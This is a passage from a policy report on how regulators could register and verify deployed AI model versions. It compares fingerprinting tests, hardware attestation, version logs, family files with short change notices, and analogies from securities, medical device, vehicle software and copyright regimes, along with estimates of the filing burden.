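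### Identifying a particular instance

*FLIPS* tries to identify which known version is answering, including its system prompt, temperature and precision. It relies on language models being bad at producing random sequences, each in its own way. The tester asks for a random sequence of two words, such as "car" and "sun", converts it to zeros and ones, and calculates 57 statistics. A classifier learns the typical pattern of each known instance from 300 sequences. To identify an unknown instance, the tester collects 32 new sequences and the classifier picks the closest match.

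The method identified the correct instance 77% of the time among 237 instances of 25 open-weight models, while an adapted older method reached at most 33%. Accuracy was 60% with eight sequences and 83% with 64. Most mistakes were between instances of the same model with different system prompts or precision.

The method is much worse at recognising an instance that is not in its database. In a test that left out about 10% of the instances, it flagged 41% of the missing ones, and only 23% of its flags were correct. In 1,000 checks with about 96 unknown instances, it would raise roughly 170 flags, of which about 40 would be correct. Most of the versions a regulator investigated because of these flags would therefore already be registered.

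| Method | Requests per check | Changes it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality test | About 250, plus as many reference answers | Another model, fine-tuning, strong quantisation | Small changes in precision |
| Log probability tracking | 48, half before and half after the suspected change | Very small changes to the weights; changes to server software | Most endpoints don't return the data |
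| Nearly tied prompts | 15 | Very small changes to the weights | Some endpoints have no such prompts |
| *API-TAIL* | 200 | Another model answering some requests | The previous release of the same model |
| *FLIPS* | 32 | Switches between known models, prompts, temperatures and precisions | Versions missing from the database |

All five would probably fail to detect that Alder retrained the safety classifier in March. Their prompts are mostly harmless, so the old and new classifiers would both let them through. To detect the change, a tester would have to send dangerous requests and compare how often the service refuses them.

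### False alarms in routine testing

Even a small false-positive rate produces many alerts when a regulator tests often. Suppose that it tests 50 endpoints every day at a rate of 1%. If no model ever changed, it should still expect

50 × 365 × 0.01 = 182.5 alerts a year,

or one every two days. Now suppose that it responds to each alert with a second, independent test at the same rate. The expected number of false alerts falls to

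182.5 × 0.01 ≈ 1.8 a year.

Log probability tracking found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, 50 endpoints would have 43 a year. If the regulator eventually noticed all of them, about four in five alerts would be false with one test, and about one in 25 with two. Models on a developer's own API could change much less often, since that study found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

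The second test also makes it easier to miss a real change. If each test detects 75% of changes, both will detect only 56% on a given day. This matters less for a lasting change, because the regulator tests again the next day. After three days, the chance of having confirmed it is

1 − (1 − 0.75²)³ ≈ 0.92.

The lower detection rate is a real loss when a faulty version is in service for only one day. A second test also does not help with alarms that have a lasting but innocent cause. If a provider installs new server software that slightly alters the answers, both tests may well raise an alarm, and someone will have to ask the provider what happened.

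### Contracts that restrict testing

Outside testers may also need the developer's permission. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine developers they studied restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. Cohere, which received the study's highest percentage score for disclosure, bans using its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products, which could plausibly cover some benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

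A developer might never enforce its terms against a university researcher, who is a different case from a competitor. But a researcher who depends on the API for other work may not want to take the risk.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a fixed period. Abraham and Bucknall point to similar protections in copyright, financial regulation and whistleblower law.

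Giving notice before a test could influence the result, so it would be better to require notice afterwards. A strict ban on commercial aims would exclude auditing companies, which may be the only organisations willing to run such tests every day. Developers have good reason to want limits on the number of requests and on the publication of dangerous answers.

A safe harbour would not remove technical obstacles. Chauvin and colleagues noticed that in September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models called through OpenRouter. This blocked their one-token test there, though OpenAI's own API still allowed it.

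### Proof from the provider

If the provider cooperates, a regulator can check the files directly. Replicate's content hashes, for instance, identify each hosted package. But a hash covers a system prompt only if the prompt is part of the package, and a tester still has to trust Replicate to run the package it names.

A signed model file has a similar limit, because the signature doesn't show which files a server later loads or which prompts and classifiers are used with them.

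Hardware attestation can show what a server loaded. The provider runs the model in a protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment. The hardware calculates hashes of the software and weights there and signs them with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An authority can then compare the hash of the weights with the one in the register without seeing the weights. The authority has to trust the manufacturer, but doesn't have to rely on the provider's account of what is running.

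Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip and found that the protected area reduced total output by about 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once, and by 15% when it handled one. These losses are modest for a busy service, but they could be different for a frontier model that runs across many chips.

The hash of the serving software is useful only if someone has checked what that software does. Cai and colleagues therefore want some of it to be open source, though an authority could presumably inspect private code in confidence. Attestation also doesn't cover parts of the service outside the protected area. If Alder ran its safety classifier on a separate server, it could replace the classifier without changing the reported hashes. The provider would have to include the classifier, router and system prompt in the attested software for the check to cover the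 deployed configuration.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle make the same check without special hardware. But Chauvin and colleagues note that one such method takes several minutes to generate a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, which is far too slow for a chatbot.

### Inspecting the version log

A regulator with legal powers can ask for the developer's internal log of what it ran and when. Of these checks, only this one can readily cover prompts, classifiers and routing as well as weights. In the EU, *FLIPS* interprets Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act as allowing full access to a model only where necessary and proportionate, and expects delays and disputes over intellectual property. Requesting a few days of the log should be easier to justify than requesting the weights.

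Outside tests can help officials choose those days. Suppose a monitor of Heron 3 confirms changes on 1 July and 14 August. The register lists lower precision and new routing on 1 July, which probably explain the first change. It has no entry for 14 August, so the authority asks Alder for its log of that week. If the log shows a server software upgrade, Alder may not have broken any rule. If it shows a retrained snapshot, Alder should have filed an entry for it.

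Officials should also check some days at random, because the March classifier change would not have raised an alarm. For those days, they can compare the log with any hashes Alder filed at the time.

A dishonest provider could keep false logs or try to defeat outside tests, and no single check can rule this out. *FLIPS* assumes an honest provider and compares its fingerprints to licence plates, which criminals can forge but which work well for most drivers. Deception is harder when the authority uses several kinds of evidence, because a false log would also have to match the attested hashes and months of answers that outsiders had collected.

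## Registering a family once and reporting changes briefly

A developer could file one full description of a model family, then a notice of about a page for each new version that states only what has changed. The authority would get a dated record of every version, and the developer would not have to describe its company, pre-training run and safeguards each time. The EU's Model Report already works partly like this, since signatories to the Code of Practice update an existing report and attach a dated list of changes.

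The weakness of a short notice is what it leaves out. If Alder reports that its May snapshot had more training on code and does not mention biology, officials will assume that the January results on biological weapons still apply. The notice is only as good as Alder's reasons for believing that the rest of the file is still true. Four older regimes deal with frequent changes in different ways:

| Regime | What the main filing covers | When a short filing is due | What the short filing contains | What requires a new main filing |
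|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf registration of securities (US) | One company's planned sales of securities | At each sale | Price, amount and terms | Expiry, usually after three years |
| Change plans for medical devices (US) | One device and a list of planned changes | Usually never; the maker keeps its own record | Not applicable | A significant change outside the plan |
| Vehicle software updates (UN Regulation 156) | One vehicle type | When an update affects the vehicle's approval | The change, test evidence and a new software number | A change too large for an extension of the approval |
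| Updates to news websites (US copyright) | There is no main filing | Once per calendar month, if the publisher wants to register | The home page as it looked on each day with updates | Not applicable |

### Securities: one registration, many sales

A company that wants to sell shares or bonds to the American public must normally register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). With a shelf registration, it registers once and sells in batches when it chooses. It files a prospectus supplement for each sale, normally within two business days of setting the price. Investors can find the remaining information in the original prospectus and the company's annual and quarterly reports. If the company qualifies for the SEC's short form, those reports automatically become part of the registration file. The SEC reformed the system in 2005 to get information to investors sooner without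 delaying sales.

The main kinds of shelf registration expire on their third anniversary, according to Mondaq (2008). After that, the company cannot use the registration for new offerings, so a missed renewal can keep it out of the market for a while. To avoid this, it can file a new registration statement before the anniversary. If the new statement needs the SEC's review, the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) allows sales under the old one to continue for up to 180 days after the anniversary. The new statement must contain everything the rules then require, so investors never have to piece together more than a few years of supplements.

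A registration usually takes effect only when the SEC declares it effective, but one filed by a "well-known seasoned issuer" takes effect immediately. Such an issuer can also pay the registration fee sale by sale. According to AccountingTools' *Shelf registration definition*, a company meets the size test if outside investors hold at least $700 million of its stock, or if it has sold at least $1 billion of non-convertible securities other than common equity for cash in the past three years.

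An AI register should not copy the size test, because the test would give the quickest treatment to the developers with the most capable models. A history of accurate notices would be a better condition. The liability rule is more useful because it makes a supplement legally part of the registration statement, so a company is still responsible for a false claim it makes in the shorter document.

### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

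A maker whose device reached the US market through the FDA's most common route must file a new submission if a software change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or makes a major change to the intended use. The maker decides for itself whether a change meets these criteria, and keeps a written justification if it doesn't file. A fix that only restores the device to its cleared specification usually doesn't need a submission.

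A maker that expects to keep improving its software can include a predetermined change control plan in its original submission. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that makers can use such a plan to avoid a new submission for each significant modification. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is guidance and not binding law, the plan should specify:

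- the changes the maker intends to make, each precise enough to test;
- how it will develop, validate and release them, including the data, the tests and the results that the changed device must achieve;
- the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the maker will control the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that finds lung nodules in scans. Its plan lets it release updates retrained on images from new scanners, provided the software still finds at least 94% of the nodules in a fixed test set. If the company wants the software to detect heart disease as well, it needs a new submission, because that is a new use. It would also need one for a significant change that the plan doesn't describe, and generally for a significant change to the plan itself.

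When the company uses the plan, it usually records the update in its own quality system and doesn't notify the FDA. This saves a lot of work, but the agency may not discover a badly tested update until it inspects the company. A register that has to show which version was in service on a given day would still need a short notice of each update.

### Vehicles: a number tied to the approval

Carmakers increasingly send new software to cars that people already own. *UN Regulation No 156*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2021), governs these updates. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, describes the regulation's aim as keeping a vehicle's software in line with its type approval, the official decision that its design meets the rules. The manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its update management system, and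 must assess every update for its effect on existing approvals.

The regulation links software to approvals through an identifier called the RXSWIN. UL Solutions' *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* gives the example of steering, which falls under UN Regulation 79. The steering identifier starts with "RX79", followed by the manufacturer's own number for the steering software. The manufacturer must change the identifier when new software leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval. It can keep the old identifier for a small correction that leads to neither, but must still be able to show which software versions the identifier covers. An inspector can read the identifier from the car and compare it with the approval papers.

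An AI register could apply this idea by giving each safety assessment its own number, separate from the snapshot identifier. If Alder released a new snapshot under the old assessment number, customers would know that Alder was relying on the earlier assessment.

The vehicle scheme also depends on the manufacturer's judgement. If the manufacturer wrongly considers an update irrelevant to the approval, the update gets no new number. Not every manufacturer has to use the identifier, since Zastrow's summary says they must manage it only "if applied". The identifier was still raising questions in March 2026, when a Japanese testing laboratory wrote a paper, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156*, asking about its use in the latest version of the regulation.

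### News websites: a month of updates in one filing

The copyright option for news websites groups many updates together without a main file. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Group Registration of Updates to a News Website* (2024) lets a publisher register a calendar month of updates to one site with a single application and a $95 fee. The publisher submits a PDF of the home page for each day it published updates, or the first 25 pages if the home page is too long to capture. National Public Radio asked for a period of three months, six months or a year. The Office refused for the time being because its electronic form could not handle longer periods and the modest fee could cover only a limited number of updates.

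The saving for publishers is large. Thirty separate applications at the standard $65 would cost $1,950. The Office saves much less, because examiners have to check the information about each work in a group. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Proposed Schedule and Analysis of Copyright Fees* (2026) estimates that processing one of these monthly claims costs $516.94. It expects an $85 fee to recover about 66% of the cost of a standard application, which implies a cost of

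$85 ÷ 0.66 ≈ $129.

A monthly claim costs about four times as much to process as a standard one, but it covers 30 days of updates, so the cost is about $17 a day. An AI authority that planned its staffing by counting filings would seriously underestimate the staff it needed if each filing covered many versions.

In July 2026, the Office proposed raising the monthly fee to $275. The Authors Guild's *Copyright Office Increases Fees in 2027* (2026) reports that a final rule on fees takes effect on 5 January 2027. News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, argued that higher fees would reduce registrations and supplied 30 letters from publishers and press associations. Its members have an interest in low fees, but they can also stop registering because copyright registration is voluntary, an option AI developers would not have under a mandatory regime.

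The monthly filing omits many changes by design. If a publisher posts a story at nine and rewrites it at noon, the daily PDF may show only one version or neither. The Office accepts material that identifies only some of the updates. Publishers that later need to prove what a page contained must rely on their own copies.

Three groups representing writers and photographers suggested submitting a sitemap instead, a machine-readable list of which pages changed and when. The Office declined, partly because such a list doesn't show the work itself. An AI notice that gave only a date and the word "retrained" would have the same problem.

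The Office also had trouble deciding who could use the option. It originally required a site to cover news on all subjects, and refused applications from Page Six, Decider and Mansion Global because their coverage was too narrow. The Office widened the definition in August (U.S. Copyright Office, 2026), and Moreno (2026) reports in *Copyright Office Lets Page Six Register Site Updates* that it then reversed the refusals. An AI register could avoid some of these disputes by defining a family by lineage, since whether two versions share a pre-training run is usually a matter of fact.

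### Where the comparison with AI models fails

Much of a model's file stays the same between versions. The developer, the pre-training run and most of the training data don't change when Alder releases another snapshot, and Alder can report a new identifier or alias as easily as a company reports the price of a bond.

A description of the changes to a model doesn't define its behaviour the way terms define a bond. Investors can learn what they are buying from a supplement that states the terms correctly, but officials can't tell from "further post-training, mainly on code" how the new snapshot will answer a question about viruses. Before OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, each change had looked beneficial on its own, and an accurate list of them would probably not have revealed the problem. A version notice therefore needs test results as well as a description, including results on subjects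 the developer didn't intend to change.

Advance plans face the same difficulty, which is why Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that they would suit general-purpose models. But a plan doesn't have to predict the result. The maker of the lung software doesn't know what retraining will do either, and has to test each update before releasing it. Alder's family file could similarly allow any post-training of the January base, as long as every version stays below agreed scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. This would control only the risks that the tests measure.

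The larger gap is that a general-purpose model has no fixed use. Officials know what to test in steering software because it has one function. Heron 3's customers might use it to teach chemistry, draft contracts or advise patients, and they can start without Alder changing anything. If each new use required a new file, Alder would constantly be filing about uses it had not introduced and might not know about. The family file could instead list the tools and types of access that Alder has assessed, which would be more workable because Alder controls them. An authority worried about a particular use, such as medical advice, would have to regulate it separately.

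### A specimen version notice

The full family file would describe Alder, the January run, the safeguards, the available tools and the complete safety assessment of the first snapshot. It would also set a ceiling for each dangerous-capability test. The notice for the May snapshot could then fit on one page. The test results here are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Family file | ALDER-F1, filed 15 January, valid for twelve months |
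| Notice | No. 2, 20 May |
| Version | heron-3-0520; the alias heron-3 points to it from 20 May |
| Previous version | heron-3-0115, still available through the API |
| Change | Further post-training on the January base, mainly on code; 10^25 FLOP |
| Configuration | System prompt and classifier as in notice 1 (March); no new tools; same reasoning limit |
| Cyberattack test, safeguards off, 400 tasks | January 38%; now 43%; margin of error 7 points; ceiling 50% |
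| Biological weapons test, safeguards off, 300 questions | January 31%; now 30%; margin of error 7 points; ceiling 40% |
| Dangerous requests refused, safeguards on, 1,000 prompts | January 97.2%; now 96.8%; margin of error 1.5 points |
| Corrections to the family file | New text for the section on coding ability |
| Known problems | Runs code without asking the user more often than heron-3-0115 |
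| Safety assessment | A1, unchanged |
| Confirmation | A named executive confirms that the rest of ALDER-F1 is true of this version |

In the notice, Alder compares the new snapshot with the one in the family file, even if it has released others in between, so that gradual changes show up. Alder can use the line for known problems to report behaviour that none of the tests measures, such as the kind that made OpenAI's expert testers uneasy about GPT-4o.

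The confirmation on the last line matters most because it makes Alder responsible for the accuracy of the rest of the file, as a company is for the accuracy of its prospectus. To confirm honestly, someone at Alder has to reread the file, which will probably take longer than filling in the form.

Someone reading the file in November would also have to combine it with every notice since January, so the authority should keep an up-to-date consolidated copy along with the original documents.

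### When the family's cover ends

The authority also needs a rule for when a short notice is no longer enough. It could read as follows:

A developer must submit a new full file before it releases a version or changes a service if any of these conditions applies:

1. The version comes from a large pre-training run that the family file doesn't cover.
2. A dangerous-capability score exceeds its ceiling, or has risen since the full file by more than the margin of error in two separate tests.
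3. The share of dangerous requests that the service refuses has fallen since the full file by more than the margin of error in two separate tests.
4. The developer is adding a tool or a type of access that the file doesn't assess, such as control of a user's computer or a public download of the weights.
5. The developer can't confirm that the file's conclusions about risk are still true.
6. Twelve months have passed since the last full file.

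In September, Alder wants to let Heron 3 reason up to ten times longer. Suppose its cyberattack score with the new limit is 54%. The ceiling is 50%, so Alder must submit a new full file before making the change, even though it has not retrained anything. Heron 4 has a new name but comes from the same January run, so Alder can launch it in November with a short notice under the September file if it meets the other conditions. Heron 3 Mini comes from a different run, so it needs its own file if the register covers models of its size.

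The fifth condition covers problems the tests miss, but it relies on the developer's honesty. The ceilings are easier to enforce, especially if officials repeat some tests with questions the developer hasn't seen.

Twelve months is much shorter than the three years for securities, because a lineage can change a great deal in a year. The exact period is a guess, and the authority could lengthen it if most renewals contain nothing new. If Alder submits its renewal on time, it should be able to keep offering its existing versions while officials review the file, as companies can with securities. It should not be able to release new versions under the expired file.

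If a new version loses its cover, older versions should keep theirs unless the problem affects them too. Customers could then stay on a version the authority already knows, and Alder could go back to it if the new one failed. After an urgent safety fix, Alder could have two business days to send the short notice and a month to submit any full file.

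## Comparing coverage and burden by developer, lineage and version

A register of developers takes the least work to run, but it identifies no model versions. Registering lineages takes slightly more work and provides little more information about versions. A full entry for every version identifies them all, but takes many times the work of developer registration. A family file with short version notices could give each version a record in less than half the hours that full entries take, as long as most updates are small.

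### Measuring coverage

A regulator can measure a register's coverage with three numbers:

- the share of versions in service that have their own record;
- the number of days between a change and its record;
- the share of incidents that investigators can tie to one version, using the register, the time of the incident and the model name the customer called.

Abraham and Bucknall suggest similar measures for public changelogs. Their "coverage gap" is the proportion of deployed versions without a changelog entry, and their "granularity gap" compares the number of changes with the number of documented updates. They estimate neither, because that would take continuous monitoring over a long period.

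The first number depends heavily on what counts as a version. In the Alder example, a register of snapshots would have recorded all four snapshots but missed the March and September changes to the chatbot. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) describes a real case. In the 13 November update, DeepSeek gave API customers who use deepseek-flash new functions such as web search and file input, and its own service now handles the tool calls and assembles the context. This changes what the model can do for a customer, but the model's name stays the same. A register could list every DeepSeek snapshot and still miss this update.

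Coverage also depends on how many of the required filings developers actually make. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low in other fields even when reporting is mandatory, as with bad reactions to vaccines. Developers are less likely to forget one statement every two years than a filing every few weeks.

### Measuring burden

The burden has one part for the developer and another for the authority:

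developer's hours = fixed hours + filings × hours per filing

authority's hours = filings × reading hours per filing

The fixed hours cover setting up an account, training staff and, if the register tracks versions, building an inventory of snapshots. All the hours below are assumptions. They include writing, checking and approving the filing, but not safety tests, which can cost far more and which the developer may run anyway.

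| Filing | Developer's hours | Authority's reading hours |
|---|---|---|
| Developer statement | 20 | 5 |
| Lineage notification | 40 | 10 |
| Full version entry or full family file | 120 | 40 |
| Short version notice | 12 | 3 |

The fixed cost is assumed to be 20 hours for developer or lineage registration and 200 hours for the other two designs.

### Ten DeepSeek releases under one name

DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat went through ten documented releases in nineteen months, from May 2024 to December 2025, and some versions lasted much longer than others. According to DeepSeek's (2025) release list, V2.5 came out on 5 September 2024, V2.5-1210 on 10 December and V3 on 26 December. According to the company's Chinese change log, the alias moved to V3.1-Terminus on 22 September 2025, to V3.2-Exp a week later and to V3.2 on 1 December.

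Registration delays matter because a version can be replaced before it is registered. A register updated only at the end of June and December would have listed V3.1-Terminus, the one-week version, on 31 December, 100 days after its release and 93 days after DeepSeek moved the alias to another model.

A dated list of versions would identify the version involved in most incidents, but not all. If someone reported a harmful answer that deepseek-chat gave on 25 September 2025, the date would point to V3.1-Terminus. An answer from 5 October could have come from either of two versions, because customers could still reach the older one under the same name through a temporary web address. DeepSeek's *V3.1-Terminus Comparison Testing* gives that address, which was due to expire on 15 October. Each reply included the version name, so a customer who had kept the full reply could tell which version they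 had used. A customer who had kept only the name in the request would also need to know which address they had used.

The number of versions depends on the rule used to count them. DeepSeek offered V3.2-Speciale for only two weeks in December 2025, at a separate address, and called this an informal deployment. A register that exempted trials would have no record of it. In the same month, deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner both pointed to V3.2, with thinking mode off and on respectively, so a register would count two models if it listed names but only one if it listed snapshots.

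The names V2 and V3 suggest that the ten releases came from two pre-training runs, although names are weak evidence of this. With two lineages, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Filings | Versions with their own record | Developer's hours | Authority's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer registration | 1 | 0 of 10 | 40 | 5 |
| Lineage registration | 2 | At most 2 of 10 | 100 | 20 |
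| Version registration | 10 | 10 of 10 | 1,400 | 400 |
| Family file with notices | 2 full files and 8 notices | 10 of 10 | 536 | 104 |

The lineage figure is "at most" two because an entry might describe the first version from each run. A notification filed before training, as in the EU, might not describe any version.

For the family file, the developer's hours are

200 + 2 × 120 + 8 × 12 = 536.

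The saving over version registration comes entirely from replacing eight full entries with eight notices, so it shrinks if notices take longer or if full entries are short:

| Changed assumption | Version registration | Family file with notices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 hours | 536 hours |
| A full filing takes 300 hours | 3,200 | 896 |
| A full filing takes 40 hours | 600 | 376 |
| A notice takes 60 hours | 1,400 | 920 |
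| Four of the eight updates need a full file | 1,400 | 968 |

The contents of an entry matter as much as the number of entries. If a version entry held only a name, a date, the parent model and a hash, it might take two hours to prepare, and all ten would take 220 hours including the fixed overhead. DeepSeek already publishes most of this information in its change log. An investigator could learn from such a register which version was in service, but nothing about its safety.

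### OpenAI's releases over thirteen months

Ten OpenAI releases, about one every six weeks, set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index between August 2025 and September 2026. The index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks. Ten is a lower bound on the number of versions, because small, cheap models and minor updates rarely set records, and one release can contain several models, as GPT-5 did. Without a full count of snapshots, it makes sense to run the comparison with 10, 20 and 30 versions.

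OpenAI does not publish how many pre-training runs these releases came from. In principle, there could have been as few as one or as many as one per release. At the rate of one or two frontier runs a year given in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thirteen months would add one or two lineages to the one behind GPT-5, for a total of two or three. Taking three:

| Design | 10 versions | 20 versions | 30 versions |
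|---|---|---|---|
| Developer registration | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Lineage registration | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Version registration | 1,400 | 2,600 | 3,800 |
| Family file with notices | 644 | 764 | 884 |

These are the developer's hours. The authority would need 400 to 1,200 hours to read full version entries, but only 141 to 201 for family files and notices. Requiring one of the family files to be renewed after twelve months would add 120 hours for OpenAI and 40 for the authority.

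The family file looks good here, but the calculation assumes that only the first version of each lineage needs a full file. The ten record-setting releases are a bad fit for that assumption, since each of them scored higher than every earlier model. If the rules demanded a new full file after a clear gain in dangerous capabilities, several of the ten might need one. If all ten did, and there were no other versions, the family file would cost 1,400 hours, exactly as much as version registration. With 30 versions, of which ten needed full files and 20 needed notices, it would cost

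200 + 10 × 120 + 20 × 12 = 1,640 hours,

which is still less than half of 3,800. Family files therefore save the most on the minor snapshots between big releases. They save little on the big releases themselves, which is probably right, because those are the ones officials most need to read about.

### Published cost estimates

Little published evidence exists on how much work such filings would take. The US Commerce Department's 2024 estimate works out to about 333 hours a year per company if fifteen companies reported. Over thirteen months, the family file in the OpenAI example would take roughly twice that time, and version registration four to ten times. Even 3,800 hours is the work of only about two full-time employees. For a company of OpenAI's size, the salaries would matter less than the time taken from the few people who know the models well enough to sign off on the filings, but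 both would burden a small developer.

Bommasani and colleagues report an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyberattacks on American critical infrastructure could cost the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) billions of dollars over ten years. They think the benefits probably far exceed the cost. A model register would cover far fewer companies, so the figure is a poor guide to what one would cost, but it shows that reading and investigating reports can become a major government expense.

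Incident reporting costs a company money only when something goes wrong, whereas version registration costs money with every release. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with narrow criteria for incident reports, because broad criteria in other reporting systems have buried useful reports among trivial ones. A version register would have the same problem if it required 120 hours of paperwork for every small fix.

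Grouped filings can also take an authority more work to process than single ones, as the U.S. Copyright Office's monthly claims for news websites do. In the calculations above, a family file takes the authority no longer to read than a single version entry. If a family file took twice as long, or 80 hours, the authority's total in the DeepSeek example would rise from 104 to 184 hours, still less than half of the 400 hours for version registration.

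### How many models a register might have to cover

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of released models above several computation thresholds in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They project the total computation available for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divide this among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and run the model 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets:

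| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning's forecast closely matched the data available when they made it. It gave 23 models above 10^25 for the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's database contained 24. In April 2025, there were about 30 above 10^25 and two above 10^26. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado) cites a separate Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If "by 2027" means the start of that year, the two forecasts are close. If it means the end, Kumar and Manning's median is more than 1.5 times Epoch AI's figure, although 30 is still just inside their range.

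The legal totals could be higher because Epoch AI's database includes only notable models, which probably makes the medians too low, and because the forecast leaves out models that other companies modify. They could also be lower, since some of the models will never be offered in the EU or the US.

A rough calculation turns the forecast into staff. In the median case, 81 − 47 = 34 new models pass 10^26 FLOP in 2028. Suppose that each has five versions, as DeepSeek's two apparent lineages did on average, and that an official works 1,700 hours a year. Full version entries would then take

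34 × 5 × 40 ÷ 1,700 = 4 officials,

while family files and notices would take

34 × (40 + 4 × 3) ÷ 1,700 ≈ 1 official.

| New models in 2028 | Officials for version registration | Officials for family files |
|---|---|---|
| 34 above 10^26 FLOP (median) | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 48 above 10^25 FLOP (median) | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| 105 above 10^25 FLOP (high forecast) | 12.4 | 3.2 |

The multiplier of five is weakly supported, because Kumar and Manning count database entries, which are neither lineages nor snapshots. Even the highest figure is small for a national regulator, but it is large for New York's DIGIT, which hired its first full-time employee for the RAISE Act this year. The figures cover only reading. Repeating a developer's tests or investigating a doubtful entry would take much more time and require staff who are harder to hire.

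A relative threshold would keep the workload steadier. Kumar and Manning expect a median of 14 to 16 new models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest training run, with little change from 2025 to 2028. A regulator could reset the threshold every three months, based on the largest existing model. But developers would find it harder to know far in advance whether a planned model would be covered, since that would depend partly on the size of their competitors' models.

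### The argument for regulating developers

So far, developer registration appears to impose little burden but achieve almost nothing. The best argument for it starts from the idea that models are the wrong thing to regulate. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose rules for any company that spends, or plans to spend, more than a set amount each year on developing advanced general-purpose AI, with $1 billion as an example. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems, and they expect the list of firms to change much more slowly than the list of models.

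They argue, in part, that nobody can define "new model" well. A strict definition would require a disclosure after every minor adjustment to the weights, and a loose one could miss the changes that matter. Counting computation raises similar problems. If a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, should the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does all of that use count as training? States could answer these questions differently and so cover different models under laws that look the same.

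They also point to dangers that do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a powerful training method from spies, or employ someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also create a risk by letting a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology work with a weaker model that has such knowledge. A registry entry for each model would not describe the combination or the security failure.

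One argument for regulating by developer compares AI with drugs and banks. American law tends to regulate drugs product by product, because what the maker does after a medicine leaves the factory rarely makes it more dangerous. It regulates banks more as institutions, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI service that the developer keeps running and changing seems closer to the bank.

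Under this approach, a developer would report at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models, including those in training. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, regardless of whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new way of connecting old models. This would have covered Alder's decision in September to let Heron 3 reason for longer, which a register of training runs would miss.

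Others have favoured model-based thresholds. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the California report warns that developer-level thresholds "may inadvertently ignore key players" and considers training computation perhaps the most attractive option. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, also preferred computation thresholds in its comments on the report, because they are measurable and track risk best for now. The report and LawAI's comments both predate Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper. The report's main example of a developer-level threshold is the number of employees, a much worse proxy for risk than research spending, so its warning does not fully address their proposal.

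The objection still has force, because a company that trains a dangerous model cheaply could stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for the largest developers will not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller ones, and that they have no very good answer for the rest. They argue that the leading companies would still need special attention.

The proposal is right that a developer can report a new capability without first deciding where one model ends and another begins. But an investigator trying to find out why a chatbot wrote attack code on 12 October needs to know which weights and which classifier were running that day. A periodic report on the company's main risks is unlikely to include that.

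These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a law must specify both who files and what they list. For example, it could apply to every company above a spending threshold and require each to keep a dated list of its snapshots. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves consider mixed designs, such as one that covers all the risky activities of any developer that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

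### What speaks for the other designs

Lineage registration gives an authority the earliest warning relative to the burden it imposes. There are few pre-training runs to record, and whether one has started is a question of fact. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* explains that pre-training has been relatively easy to oversee because it needs huge quantities of chips and energy, which governments can track, and because its results have been roughly predictable from its inputs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that a state could also make access to the best chips conditional on joining the scheme.

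These advantages weaken as developers get more of their gains after pre-training, because the lineage entry then reveals less about the models they sell. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, people once assumed that pre-training took about 99% of a model's training computation, but by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training's share at 10 to 20% and expected it to grow.

Full version registration has the advantage of simplicity. Every new snapshot needs an entry, so nobody has to decide whether a change is "material", and officials can see what the developer claims about a given version without piecing it together from a file and a series of notices. The main argument against it is that most of the 120 hours would go on repeating information.

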